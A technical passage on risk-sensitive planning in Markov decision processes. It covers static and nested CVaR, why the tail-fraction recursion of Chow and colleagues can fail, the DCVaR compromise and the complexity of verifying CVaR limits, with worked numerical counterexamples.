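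They show that this works only if the objective satisfies a condition called indifference to mixtures. If one set of distributions scores at least as well as another in every state, it must also score at least as well when the state is random. The expectation of any function of the total satisfies this condition, including the expected excess over a fixed threshold. CVaR does not, as the reversal in the two-step system showed. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore handle CVaR by choosing the initial stock, just as Bäuerle and Ott choose $z$. They note that earlier work found that, without stock, distributional methods could optimise only exponential utilities, the objectives for which a simple recursion already exists.

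For discounted systems that run forever, their guarantees also require that a small change in the distribution change the score only slightly. The probability of earning more than zero fails this condition. For example, suppose a planner can either earn 1 now, which ends the run, or earn nothing and choose again. Waiting once leaves the probability of eventually earning something at 1, so the planner may wait at every step and never earn anything. The expected excess satisfies the condition, so their guarantees cover it.

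For CVaR alone, storing distributions cannot improve on the exact policy and takes more memory. Storing them is more useful when a specification combines several requirements, because the stored distribution also gives the expected cost, the VaR and the CVaR at other tail fractions for the chosen policy. However, these figures only show whether that policy meets the requirements, and a different policy might meet them better.

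Muni and colleagues describe two other recent methods. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2026) propose another recursion on distributions, which Muni and colleagues say has the same delayed signal as the 2011 method. Kim and Min (2026) recover a recursion for static CVaR by learning two functions, one for the value of the tail and one for its probability. Muni and colleagues object that this requires two approximations instead of one and works only for a fixed number of steps. The fixed number of steps is not a problem for a specification that covers a mission of known length.

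### The maximum cost along a run

So far the costs add up over the run, but some harms depend on its worst moment. If a river rises two metres above its banks, the damage may be much the same whether or not it also rose ten centimetres on earlier days. Chapman, Fauß and Smith also enlarge the state to minimise the CVaR of the maximum cost along a run.

Let $M$ be the largest single cost in the run. The extra variable $y$ starts at the threshold $z$ and rises whenever a larger cost occurs. The planner minimises its expected final value:

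$$G_T(s,y) = y, \qquad G_t(s,y) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; G_{t+1}\big(s',\, \max(y,\, c(s,a,s'))\big).$$

At the end, $y$ is the larger of $z$ and $M$, so $y - z$ equals $(M-z)_+$. The threshold formula then gives the lowest CVaR of the maximum as the minimum over $z$ of $z + (G_0(s_0,z) - z)/\alpha$. The proof is the same as before. The table is often much smaller than for a total cost. With whole-number costs from 0 to 100, $y$ needs at most 101 values, regardless of the run's length. The budget needed about 10,000 values for 100 steps.

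In control theory, a safe set is the set of starting states from which a controller can keep a system out of danger. The risk-sensitive version, for a limit $r$ and a tail fraction α, contains every starting state from which some policy keeps the CVaR of the maximum cost at or below $r$.

Suppose a reservoir overflows in 2% of runs from either of two starting levels, even under the best policy. From the lower level, the overflow reaches 1 metre in 1.5% of runs and 5 metres in 0.5%. From the higher level, the percentages are reversed. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of the maximum overflow is 0.8 metres from the lower level and 1.6 metres from the higher one. A CVaR limit of 1 metre therefore admits only the lower level, while a limit on the probability of overflow would admit both or neither. Because the recursion computes $G_0$ for every starting state, a single backward pass gives the safe set for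 any $r$ and α.

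## Splitting the tail fraction across successor states

Another way to account for the past is to adjust the tail fraction. In the two-step system with α = 0.6, a controller that evaluated Choice at a tail fraction of one fifth kept to the right plan. A second family of methods uses this adjusted fraction, instead of the remaining budget, as the extra state variable. These methods compute the CVaR of a given policy exactly. Researchers also used them to search for the best policy, until Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the search can fail.

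### The decomposition for a fixed policy

Suppose the first move leads to state $s$ with probability $p_s$, and the policy is fixed. Give each successor its own tail fraction $\alpha_s$ between 0 and 1, so that their probability-weighted average is α. Pflug and Pichler proved in 2016 that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{(\alpha_s)} \Big\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_s p_s\,\alpha_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_s}(C \mid s) \;:\; \sum_s p_s\,\alpha_s = \alpha,\;\; 0\le\alpha_s\le 1 \Big\}.$$

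In the two-step system, with Gamble chosen in Choice and α = 0.6, the best split assigns a tail fraction of 1 to Bad and 0.2 to Choice. The formula then gives $(0.5\times1\times100 + 0.5\times0.2\times80)/0.6 = 96.67$, which is the correct CVaR.

The formula is correct because the worst fraction α of all runs contains some share of the runs through each successor, and these must be the worst runs through that successor. Using those shares as the tail fractions gives the CVaR. Any other split also selects runs with a combined probability of α, so their average cost cannot exceed that of the worst fraction α.

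Hau and colleagues give a short proof from the reweighting formula, in which an adversary raises the probabilities of costly outcomes by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. They group the adversary's weights by successor state. Once the total weight on each state is fixed, the limits on individual outcomes apply to each state separately, and the remaining problem within each state is again a CVaR, at tail fraction $\alpha_s$. The same step works at every later branching point, so a planner can evaluate a policy recursively.

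### Value iteration over tail fractions

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this evaluation into a method for choosing actions. Their value function depends on the state and on a tail fraction $y$ between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of steps and undiscounted costs, the recursion is

$$V_t(s,y) = \min_a \max_{(y_{s'})} \frac{1}{y}\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,y_{s'}\,\big[c(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s',y_{s'})\big],$$

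where the new fractions $y_{s'}$ lie between 0 and 1 and average to $y$. The controller starts with $y = \alpha$. After each move it replaces $y$ with the fraction that the maximisation assigned to the state it has reached, and looks up the action for the new pair.

In the two-step system with α = 0.6, the recursion gives Choice a tail fraction of 0.2. Safe scores better than Gamble at that fraction, and the recursion returns the true optimum, 93.33.

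One can also interpret tail fractions in terms of modelling errors. Chow and colleagues proved that the CVaR of a policy equals its highest expected cost when an adversary may distort the transition probabilities at every step, provided that the distortion factors along any run multiply to at most $1/\alpha$. At α = 0.01 the product can be at most 100, so the adversary could make two transitions in a run ten times as likely, but not three. The current tail fraction determines how much distortion is left. When it reaches 1, the adversary can no longer distort the probabilities, and the controller minimises expected cost.

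Tracking a tail fraction instead of a budget was attractive mainly because it keeps the table small. A tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, while the range of a budget depends on the costs and the length of the run. For a system with 1,000 states, a grid of 100 tail fractions needs 100,000 values per step, whatever the costs are, whereas the budget table in the 100-step example needed up to 10 million. Each update requires an extra optimisation over splits, but Chow and colleagues showed that this problem is concave, so standard methods solve it reliably. They interpolated linearly between grid points.

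They also proved that, with discounting, each update brings any two value functions closer together, so the values converge to a unique solution. The convergence result holds, but the solution can differ from the lowest achievable CVaR, which they claimed it equals for every state and every tail fraction at once. They described their algorithm as the first, to their knowledge, to find globally optimal policies for non-trivial problems of this kind, and tested it on path planning in a grid with thousands of states.

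### The swap that fails

The decomposition holds for a policy that is fixed before anyone splits the tail. Finding the best policy therefore means minimising over policies a quantity that is itself a maximum over splits. The recursion does this in the opposite order. The value $V_{t+1}(s',y_{s'})$ already contains the best later action for the fraction $y_{s'}$, so the recursion chooses the split first and lets the later actions respond to it. Write $F(\pi, \text{split})$ for the weighted sum in the decomposition. In a problem with one random move followed by one decision, the true optimum is on the left and the recursion computes the right-hand side:

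$$\min_\pi \max_{\text{split}} F(\pi,\text{split}) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{split}} \min_\pi F(\pi,\text{split}).$$

The inequality always holds, because choosing a policy after seeing the split is never worse than choosing it beforehand. The two sides are equal if $F$ has a saddle point, meaning a policy and a split that are each best against the other. Hau and colleagues say that Chow and colleagues explicitly assumed a saddle point exists, and that some later papers assumed it implicitly.

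The counterexample uses two equally likely states and α = 0.5. Each cost is 100 minus the original reward. In the first state, the risky action has a cost of 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while the sure action always has a cost of 100. The second state has no choice of action and a cost of 90.

With the sure action, half of all runs cost 100 and the others cost 90, so the true CVaR is 100. With the risky action, the worst half of the runs consists of the 20% that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so the true CVaR is $(0.2\times150+0.3\times90)/0.5 = 114$. The sure action is therefore better, and randomising between the two does not help, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100.

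If the first state gets a tail fraction of $x$, the second gets $1-x$. The decomposition then gives these values:

| Tail fraction $x$ in the first state | Risky action | Sure action | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 98 | 78 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The true CVaR of each action is the highest value in its column, 114 or 100. The recursion takes the highest value in the last column, 96, which no policy achieves. It underestimates the sure action's CVaR because it switches to the risky action at $x = 1$, where the sure action's tail lies.

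This error did not arise in the two-step system at α = 0.6 because the tail there contains the same share of the runs through each state, whichever action the controller takes. In the counterexample, the second state's cost of 90 lies between the first state's possible costs, so the action determines how much of the tail comes from each state.

A finer grid does not help, because it only brings the result closer to 96, the value the exact recursion gives with a continuous tail fraction and no rounding.

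The error can make a safety specification seem achievable when it is not. Suppose the limit on CVaR is 98 and no controller can meet it. If the recursion returns 96, the designer wrongly concludes that a suitable controller exists. The recursion never returns more than the lowest achievable CVaR, because every swap can only lower the value. If an exact run of the recursion returns 99, then no policy meets a limit of 98, but a result below the limit does not prove that some policy meets it.

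### Choosing the wrong action

In this counterexample, the recursion's best split is $x = 0.6$, where the two actions tie. A planner that broke the tie in favour of the sure action would return the optimal policy but compute the wrong value for it.

In a problem with one random move followed by one decision, a gap can arise only if actions tie at the recursion's chosen split. If one action is strictly best in every state at that split, those actions remain best under small changes to it, so the recursion's value and the policy's own value are the same nearby. The chosen split is therefore a local maximum of the policy's value. Because that value is concave in the split, the local maximum is also global, and the value there is the policy's true CVaR.

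In an appendix, Hau and colleagues give an example in which every way of breaking the tie leads to a bad policy. There are again two equally likely states. With each reward subtracted from 600, the second state costs 400 and the first offers three actions:

- Bold costs 1,200 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise.
- Moderate costs 700 or 200 with equal probability.
- Fixed always costs 600.

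At α = 0.5, the decomposition gives:

| Tail fraction in the first state | Bold | Moderate | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 600 | 475 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 550 | 500 |
| 1 | 300 | 450 | 600 |
| True CVaR (highest value over all splits) | 600 | 550 | 600 |

Moderate is the best action, with a CVaR of 550. The recursion never chooses it, because at every tail fraction either Bold or Fixed does better. It selects a tail fraction of 0.5, where Bold and Fixed tie, and returns 500. The true CVaR is 600 whether the controller then takes Bold or Fixed.

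Moderate is a compromise between Fixed and Bold. Fixed does badly if the whole tail lies in the first state, and Bold does badly if only the worst quarter of that state's runs are in the tail. Moderate never does very badly at any split, which is what matters for a controller that must choose an action before knowing the split. The recursion does not reflect this advantage because it assumes that the controller already knows the split.

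Moderate is the only optimal action for α between 0.375 and 0.6875. At lower values the recursion can do even worse. For α = 0.3 it still gives the first state a fraction of 0.5, and Hau and colleagues break the tie in favour of Bold, which has a CVaR of about 733. The cost of Fixed never exceeds 600, so the supposedly cautious policy has a higher average tail cost than the worst possible cost of an available alternative. Hau and colleagues also show that the loss has no upper limit as the stakes in Bold grow, and that for any tail fraction strictly between 0 and 1, the recursion fails on some variant of the example.

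### Why the same idea works for VaR

VaR has a similar decomposition, but the optimisation over splits goes the other way:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{(\alpha_s)} \max_s\, \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_s}(C\mid s), \qquad \sum_s p_s\,\alpha_s = \alpha.$$

A cost level $v$ is high enough if the total cost exceeds it with probability at most α. To check this, the planner gives each successor $s$ an allowance $\alpha_s$ and verifies that the probability of exceeding $v$ after reaching $s$ is at most $\alpha_s$. Larger allowances lower the result, so the planner minimises over the ways of dividing them as well as over policies, and the order of these two minimisations doesn't matter. The planner must also swap the minimum over policies with the maximum over successors, which doesn't change the result because the action in each state can be chosen separately.

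With the costs of the first counterexample and α = 0.3, the risky action has a VaR of 90, since the cost exceeds 90 in only 20% of runs. The sure action has a VaR of 100. The recursion can allow the first state to exceed the level in 40% of its runs and the second in 20%. With the risky action, the first state then has a VaR of 0 and the second has a VaR of 90. The larger value, 90, is the correct answer.

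Li, Zhong and Brandeau published a similar recursion for quantiles in 2022. Hau and colleagues correct its treatment of cases where an interval of values qualifies as the quantile, and prove that their version finds an optimal policy for any fixed number of steps. Their quantile method does not replace a CVaR method in a specification about severity.

Splitting the tail fraction works less well for Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR) than for CVaR. Ni and Lai proposed such a decomposition for EVaR in 2022, but Hau and colleagues show that it fails even when there are no actions to choose. In their example, converted to costs, the cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is 0.75. The decomposition gives 0.67, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.86. They derive a corrected formula that evaluates a fixed policy exactly, but it also fails when a planner uses it to choose actions.

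### The fraction the controller carries

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the cause of these failures in how the recursion evaluates a single policy. They consider policies that choose actions based on the state and the current tail fraction. They define the evaluation gap as the difference between the recursion's value for such a policy and the CVaR of the policy's actual costs. The recursion's value never exceeds this CVaR.

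They prove that the gap is zero exactly when it is possible to assign a tail fraction to every partial run in a way that satisfies three conditions:

1. The fraction starts at α. At the end of a run it is 1 if the run belongs to the tail and 0 if it does not, with values in between for runs on the boundary.
2. At each branching point, the fractions of the successors average to the current fraction.
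3. The policy's action at each assigned fraction is the action that the run actually took.

They test these conditions on the three-action example at α = 0.5. The recursion's policy takes Bold if the tail fraction is above 0.5 and Fixed otherwise. The controller reaches the first state with a fraction of 0.5 and takes Fixed, so runs through this state cost 600 and runs through the other cost 400. The runs through the first state are therefore the worst half of all runs, so the first two conditions require a fraction of 1 there. But the policy takes Bold at a fraction of 1, which contradicts the third condition.

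This is why the recursion returns 500 instead of 600. When it evaluates moving more of the tail into the first state, it computes the result as if the controller would detect the change and switch to Bold, which has an expected cost of only 300. The real controller cannot detect the change, so it uses the value 0.5 that the planner computed in advance and takes Fixed.

Some policies that depend on the tail fraction have no gap. Godbout and Durand give another policy for the same system, which takes Moderate at fractions of 0.5 or more and Fixed below that. It satisfies all three conditions, and the recursion correctly values it at 550, the best achievable CVaR. The augmented state can therefore represent the optimal policy, but value iteration does not select it because the flawed policy appears to score 500.

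A policy that ignores the tail fraction always satisfies the third condition, so it has no gap. The designer can therefore check the recursion's output by adding the controller's tail fraction to the system's state, as ordinary memory, and evaluating the resulting fixed policy with a second, separate tail fraction. In the example, the controller's fraction stays at 0.5 while the evaluator's moves to 1, which gives the true CVaR of 600. The check shows whether a given policy meets the limit, but another policy may pass even if this one fails.

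### One policy for every starting level

Chow and colleagues presented it as an advantage that a single run of their algorithm would give the best policy for every α. Godbout and Durand show that this is impossible in general, whatever algorithm one uses. Their proof uses the three-action example again:

| Starting α | Best action in the first state | CVaR | Correct tail fraction there |
|---|---|---|---|
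| 0.25 | Fixed | 600 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Moderate | 550 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Bold | 466.67 | 0.5 |

With Fixed and α = 0.25, for example, the tail consists of half of the runs through the first state. With Bold and α = 0.75, it contains every run through the second state and again half of the runs through the first, made up of the quarter that cost 1,200 and another quarter that cost nothing. The controller therefore reaches the same state with the same tail fraction in all three cases but needs a different action each time, so no single policy on this augmented state can be optimal for all three starting levels.

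Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each level α of interest. The budget method's table works for every α, although they describe that method as also limited to one level at a time. The budget also distinguishes the three cases. Their best starting thresholds are 600, 400 and 0, so the controller reaches the first state with a different budget in each case.

They still consider tail fractions promising, because a range from 0 to 1 is easy to divide into a grid in any application. They leave open how common evaluation gaps are, and whether every history-dependent policy has a version without a gap for a given starting level. If every such policy does, an exact method for a single α might exist.

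### The published methods affected

Hau and colleagues say that their counterexample contradicts optimality claims in several papers besides Chow and colleagues'. Stanko and Macek (2019) proposed a faster version of the algorithm. Ding and Feinberg (2022 and 2023) used the decomposition to derive optimal policies, and Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) extended it, without proof, to problems in which the controller is still learning the transition probabilities. Jin and colleagues (2019) applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

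*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach* (2019) is also on the list. Its argument for using CVaR does not depend on the algorithm, but its computed safe sets might. If the recursion understates the lowest CVaR achievable from a starting state, the safe set can include states from which no controller can keep CVaR within the limit. Hau and colleagues credit this paper and a 2022 follow-up with hinting that the swap might not be valid.

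They also thank Yinlam Chow, first author on the 2015 paper, for comments that inspired their work. Godbout and Durand accept the refutation and describe the earlier optimality proofs as tentative. Neither paper disputes Pflug and Pichler's original result, which concerned only fixed policies.

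## Changing the objective to nested CVaR

Tracking a remaining budget or a tail fraction keeps static CVaR as the objective but enlarges the state. The alternative is to keep the original state and change the objective to nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the risk value of the next step, instead of once to the total cost. The Bellman recursion then works with CVaR in place of the expectation. Ruszczyński set out the theory for a broad class of risk measures in *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (2010).

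### The recursion

For a Markov policy and a run of three moves with costs $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, nested CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(c_0 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(c_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c_2 \mid s_2)\,\big|\, s_1\big)\Big).$$

The innermost term is the CVaR of the last cost, calculated in the state where the last move begins. Each earlier step adds the cost of its own move and takes the CVaR again. Let $N_t(s)$ be the lowest nested CVaR of the cost still to come, with $N_T(s) = 0$. Feinberg and Ding (2026), in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, write the recursion with the reweighting formula:

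$$N_t(s) = \min_a \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi_{s'}\,\big[c(s,a,s') + N_{t+1}(s')\big], \qquad \sum_{s'} \xi_{s'} = 1,\quad 0 \le \xi_{s'} \le \frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\alpha}.$$

The only difference from the expected-cost recursion is that an adversary may reweight the next states before the planner averages over them.

Both facts behind the Bellman recursion hold for this objective. The tower property holds by definition, because the nested CVaR of a run is the CVaR of the first cost plus the nested CVaR of the rest. A planner can therefore replace everything after a state with one number. Monotonicity holds because the weights $\xi_{s'}$ are never negative, so a lower value in one successor state cannot raise the value of the whole plan. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) proves this for coherent one-step measures in general. Past costs add the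 same constant to every option, so the best action depends only on the state and the step.

Conversely, every time-consistent measure of total cost is a chain of one-step measures, a theorem that *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) describes as central to the field. A designer who insists on time consistency must therefore use some nested objective.

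### The two-step system

At α = 0.6, the recursion selects Gamble, because its CVaR in Choice is 53.33 and Safe's is 60. From the start, Gamble's nested CVaR is 92.22, the CVaR of 100 and 53.33 with equal probability, but its static CVaR is 96.67. Safe's nested and static CVaR are both 93.33.

If the specification limits static CVaR to 95, a designer who checked the nested value instead would approve Gamble, which breaks the limit. Nested CVaR at the same α is therefore not always an upper bound on static CVaR, although it applies a cautious measure twice. The reason lies in how each adversary may change the probabilities:

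| Outcome with Gamble | Actual probability | Worst static reweighting | Worst nested reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, cost 100 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Gamble lost, cost 80 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Gamble won, cost 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Expected cost | 66 | 96.67 | 92.22 |

The static adversary may multiply the probability of each complete run by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67. It makes Choice less likely, so it can raise the chance of losing once there from 0.4 to 1, a factor of 2.5, and still keep the whole run within the limit. The nested adversary faces the limit of 1.67 separately at each step, so it can raise that chance only to 0.667, however unlikely it has made Choice.

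In other systems, the separate limits make the nested adversary stronger, because it can use the full factor at both steps and multiply the probability of a run by 2.78. If Bad had zero cost, Gamble would have a nested CVaR of 44.44 and a static CVaR of 26.67.

### Measures that do bound static CVaR

Iancu and colleagues show that neither static nor nested CVaR bounds the other in general, and then ask which nested measures do bound static CVaR. For two steps, replacing CVaR with an expectation at either step of the nested measure always gives a lower bound. Using CVaR at the first step and the worst case at the second always gives an upper bound.

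| Measure at α = 0.6 | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the conditional CVaRs (lower bound) | 76.67 | 80 |
| CVaR of the conditional expected costs (lower bound) | 88.67 | 93.33 |
| Nested CVaR (no bound) | 92.22 | 93.33 |
| Static CVaR | 96.67 | 93.33 |
| CVaR of the conditional worst cases (upper bound) | 96.67 | 93.33 |

The order matters, because taking the worst case at the first step and CVaR at the second does not always give an upper bound on the static CVaR. Suppose Bad cost 50 and the controller gambled. The conditional CVaRs would be 50 and 53.33, so this measure would give 53.33, which is below the static CVaR of 60.

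Iancu and colleagues also identify the tightest upper bound that is both coherent and time-consistent. At each branching point, the nested adversary may choose any distribution over the next states that the static adversary could have produced there. For CVaR, this gives another chain of CVaRs, which becomes more cautious as the run proceeds. At a state that the run reaches with probability $p$, the tail fraction is $(\alpha - 1 + p)/p$, or the worst case replaces CVaR if $p$ is at most $1-\alpha$. In Choice, the tail fraction is one fifth, the same fraction that kept the controller to its plan before.

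When α is small, this bound is close to worst-case analysis. At α = 0.01, it uses the worst case in every state that the run reaches with probability 0.99 or less, which in most systems is nearly every state after the first random move. The fraction also depends on $p$, which depends on the controller's earlier actions, and a planner working backwards has not yet chosen those.

### Compounding

Over $T$ steps, the nested adversary can multiply the probability of a run by up to $1/\alpha^T$. Nested CVaR at $\alpha$ therefore never exceeds static CVaR at $\alpha^T$, but $\alpha^T$ can be extremely small. With ten steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, the nested adversary can multiply a run's probability by up to $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, while the static adversary can multiply it by at most 20.

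Suppose a machine runs for ten steps, with an independent 5% chance at each step of a fault that costs 1. The expected cost is 0.5, and the static CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 2.25. The nested CVaR is 10, the worst possible cost, because the adversary can make a fault certain at every step. The actual probability of ten faults in one run is about one in 10 trillion.

The result also depends on how the modeller divides up time. Modelling the same ten operations as two steps of five would give a nested CVaR of about 2.95, and modelling them as one step would give 2.25. The machine and the distribution of its total cost are the same in all three models.

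Iancu and colleagues report that managers they spoke to suspected nested measures of being "overly conservative", because these measures compound extreme values of extreme values. The machine example is consistent with this, but the two-step system shows that a designer cannot rely on nested CVaR being conservative. The error can go in either direction, and the designer has to calculate the static CVaR to find out which.

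### What the approver is asked to accept

A tester can check a static CVaR limit by running the system many times and recording only each run's total cost. Total costs are not enough to calculate nested CVaR, because it also depends on when the uncertainty resolves. Iancu and colleagues object that applying the same risk measure at every step gives a result that is hard to interpret and has no immediate relation to the original measure. Muni and colleagues similarly note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that nested risk need not measure the tail of the overall result.

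But nested CVaR has a plain meaning if the approver worries about errors in the model. A limit of 20 at α = 0.9 guarantees that the expected cost is at most 20 even if, at every step, any transition probability is up to 11% higher than the modeller assumed. For this purpose α should be close to 1, and compounding is appropriate because a model that is wrong at one step may well be wrong at the next. This is a reasonable safety requirement, but it limits an average under a pessimistic model, so it does not express a judgement about rare, severe failures.

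The case for nested measures in robotics is based on axioms. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2020), Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot's risk measure should satisfy a list of rationality axioms, and should also be time-consistent when the robot makes a sequence of decisions. Muni and colleagues cite the same paper to support their point that nested policies tend to be harder to interpret.

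Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a practical version of the argument. If a controller minimises expected cost subject to a limit on risk, its plan may meet the limit at the start but break it when the controller re-evaluates the risk later. This can happen even if the objective and the constraint are each time-consistent. To prevent it, they add the current risk limit to the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action and sets a limit for every successor state, so that meeting those limits guarantees that the current limit is met.

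In the two-step system, a limit of 93 on nested CVaR at the start becomes a limit of 58 in Choice, since $(0.5 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 58)/0.6 = 93$. Gamble meets that limit and Safe does not. Splitting a requirement this way helps verification, because separate teams can certify separate stages. But when nested CVaR is a constraint on some other objective, the planner again needs an extra continuous state variable, and the main reason to use nested CVaR was to avoid one.

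A controller that always follows the verified policy never re-evaluates the risk, so a designer who cares about the worst runs can keep static CVaR and accept the larger table.

### Planning for a rover

Ahmadi and colleagues applied nested CVaR to a simulated rover crossing a grid to reach a goal. Obstacles fill a quarter of the cells, and the rover does not always move in the intended direction. The penalty is 1 for an ordinary move and 5 for hitting an obstacle. After computing each policy, they made the map less reliable by letting some obstacles shift to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.2. They simulated 100 runs per policy and counted those that ended in a collision.

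| Grid | Expected cost | Nested CVaR, α = 0.7 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 | 39% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 × 10 | 46% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 × 20 | 58% | 21% | 15% |

Planning took about as long for nested CVaR as for expected cost, at most 1.36 seconds. A nested version of EVaR at α = 0.3 lowered the collision rates further, to between 7% and 12%, and took up to 2.78 seconds.

The improvement over expected cost is far too large to be chance, but with 100 runs, the differences between the two CVaR columns could be due to chance. The improvement is consistent with the view that nested CVaR protects against a faulty model, since the test changed the map. However, the expected-cost planner's objective counted a collision as no worse than five ordinary moves, so a higher collision cost might also have made its paths safer. The experiment did not test a higher collision cost or static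 CVaR.

The nested cost can be infinite even when every policy has some chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, contrary to what Ahmadi and colleagues claim in the theory behind their experiment. Consider the grid robot whose move east succeeds with probability 0.6. If each attempt costs 1 and α is at most 0.4, the adversary can make every attempt fail. The nested cost $J$ must then satisfy $J = 1 + J$, so it is infinite, even though the static CVaR is finite. Their proof wrongly assumes that reweighting cannot raise the probability that the robot has not yet reached the goal. The costs they computed for the rover were finite, but a designer who used the method at α = 0.01 would have no guarantee of a finite cost.

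### An objective between the two

Feinberg and Ding propose a compromise, Dynamically augmented CVaR (DCVaR), that lets the tail fraction vary during the run. DCVaR is the objective that Chow and colleagues' 2015 recursion over tail fractions actually minimises. That recursion can return a value below the CVaR of every available policy.

They describe planning as a game in which the controller chooses actions and an opponent, Nature, divides the tail fraction among the successor states. To raise the expected cost of a fixed deterministic policy to its static CVaR, Nature may need to know what the controller will do later. DCVaR allows Nature only strategies that are optimal for the whole game against a controller that can see the current tail fraction. This restriction can only lower the result, so the DCVaR of a fixed deterministic policy never exceeds its static CVaR.

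Nested CVaR has almost the same recursion as DCVaR, but it resets the tail fraction to α at every step. DCVaR carries the changed fraction forward, so the total distortion along a run never exceeds $1/\alpha$. In the two-step system at α = 0.6, minimising DCVaR selects Safe, whereas minimising nested CVaR selects Gamble.

In the example with Bold, Moderate and Fixed at α = 0.5, the restriction on Nature leads a planner that minimises DCVaR to reject Moderate, the action with the lowest static CVaR. Moderate has a DCVaR of 550, while Bold and Fixed each have 500.

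Feinberg and Ding argue that DCVaR is the more natural objective because Nature's choices should not depend on decisions the controller has not yet made. They also give an algorithm that constructs an optimal policy for a given starting level, which the controller can follow without observing the later tail fractions. Their argument is persuasive if Nature represents a real opponent. In a static CVaR requirement, however, Nature is only a way to pick out the worst runs, and which runs are worst depends on the controller's later decisions.

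## How hard it is to verify a CVaR requirement exactly

Whether a model checker can decide a static CVaR requirement, and how long that takes as the model grows, depends mostly on how a run's cost arises. If the cost depends only on where the run ends, a CVaR limit is nearly as easy to decide as a limit on expected cost. If costs accumulate until the system reaches a goal, the known exact algorithms can take exponential time. If those costs can also be negative, nobody knows whether any algorithm works in every case.

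Limits on expected cost are easy to check in all three cases. Piribauer and Baier (2024) point out in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that algorithms decide them in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the model's description.

### Costs fixed by the final state

Křetínský and Meggendorfer proved that a CVaR limit can still be decided in polynomial time when a run incurs a cost only when it reaches one of several final states, each with its own cost. A delivery robot, for example, might reach the right address, reach the wrong one or fall into a canal.

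This follows from the threshold formula, because for a fixed threshold $z$ the planner only has to minimise the expected excess of the cost over $z$. That usually requires tracking the remaining budget, but here the budget does not change until the run ends. The planner can therefore replace each final cost $r(s)$ with $(r(s)-z)_+$ and solve an ordinary expected-cost problem on the original states. The best threshold is always one of the final costs, so with ten final states there are at most ten such problems to solve. Each has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so a policy of this kind is enough for a single CVaR limit.

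Other models of risk differ on this point. Cumulative prospect theory aims to describe how people make decisions under uncertainty. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* that optimal policies under this theory need no memory but may have to randomise.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer use a linear program, which can also handle limits on expected cost and VaR. A linear program looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time. This one has three kinds of variables:

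- $y_a$ is the expected number of times that the controller takes action $a$.
- $x_s$ is the probability that the run ends in final state $s$.
- $w_s$ is the part of $x_s$ that belongs to the tail.

The first constraints ensure that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it, except that runs stop in final states. The others depend on a guess $v$ for the VaR. All of $x_s$ belongs to the tail if $s$ costs more than $v$, none of it if $s$ costs less, and any part of it if $s$ costs exactly $v$. The tail must have total probability α. A CVaR limit $c$ and an expected-cost limit $e$ then become

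$$\sum_s w_s\, r(s) \le \alpha c, \qquad \sum_s x_s\, r(s) \le e.$$

The algorithm tries each final cost as the guess.

One of their examples, converted to costs, has two actions. Steady always costs 5, while Chancy costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Suppose the limits are 4 on expected cost and 8 on CVaR at α = 0.05. Steady exceeds the expected-cost limit because its expected cost is 5, and Chancy exceeds the CVaR limit because its CVaR is 10. Suppose instead that the controller takes Chancy with probability $y$, and we guess a VaR of 5. The tail then consists of the fraction $0.1y$ of runs that cost 10, with runs that cost 5 making up the rest. The CVaR constraint is $10(0.1y) + 5(0.05-0.1y) \le 0.4$, so $y$ can be at most 0.3. The expected-cost constraint is $5(1-y) + y \le 4$, so $y$ must be at least 0.25. Any $y$ from 0.25 to 0.3 meets both limits, but no deterministic policy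 does.

This program searches for a policy that meets the limits. Strict verification means checking whether any policy breaks them, which is even simpler for a CVaR limit. The worst policy and the worst tail both maximise the same sum, so a single linear program finds the highest CVaR without guesses. But the worst policy may randomise. At α = 0.2, Steady and Chancy each have a CVaR of 5, but a controller that takes Chancy with probability 8/9 has a CVaR of about 7.2. A verifier that checked only deterministic policies would wrongly certify a limit of 6.

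### Long-run averages

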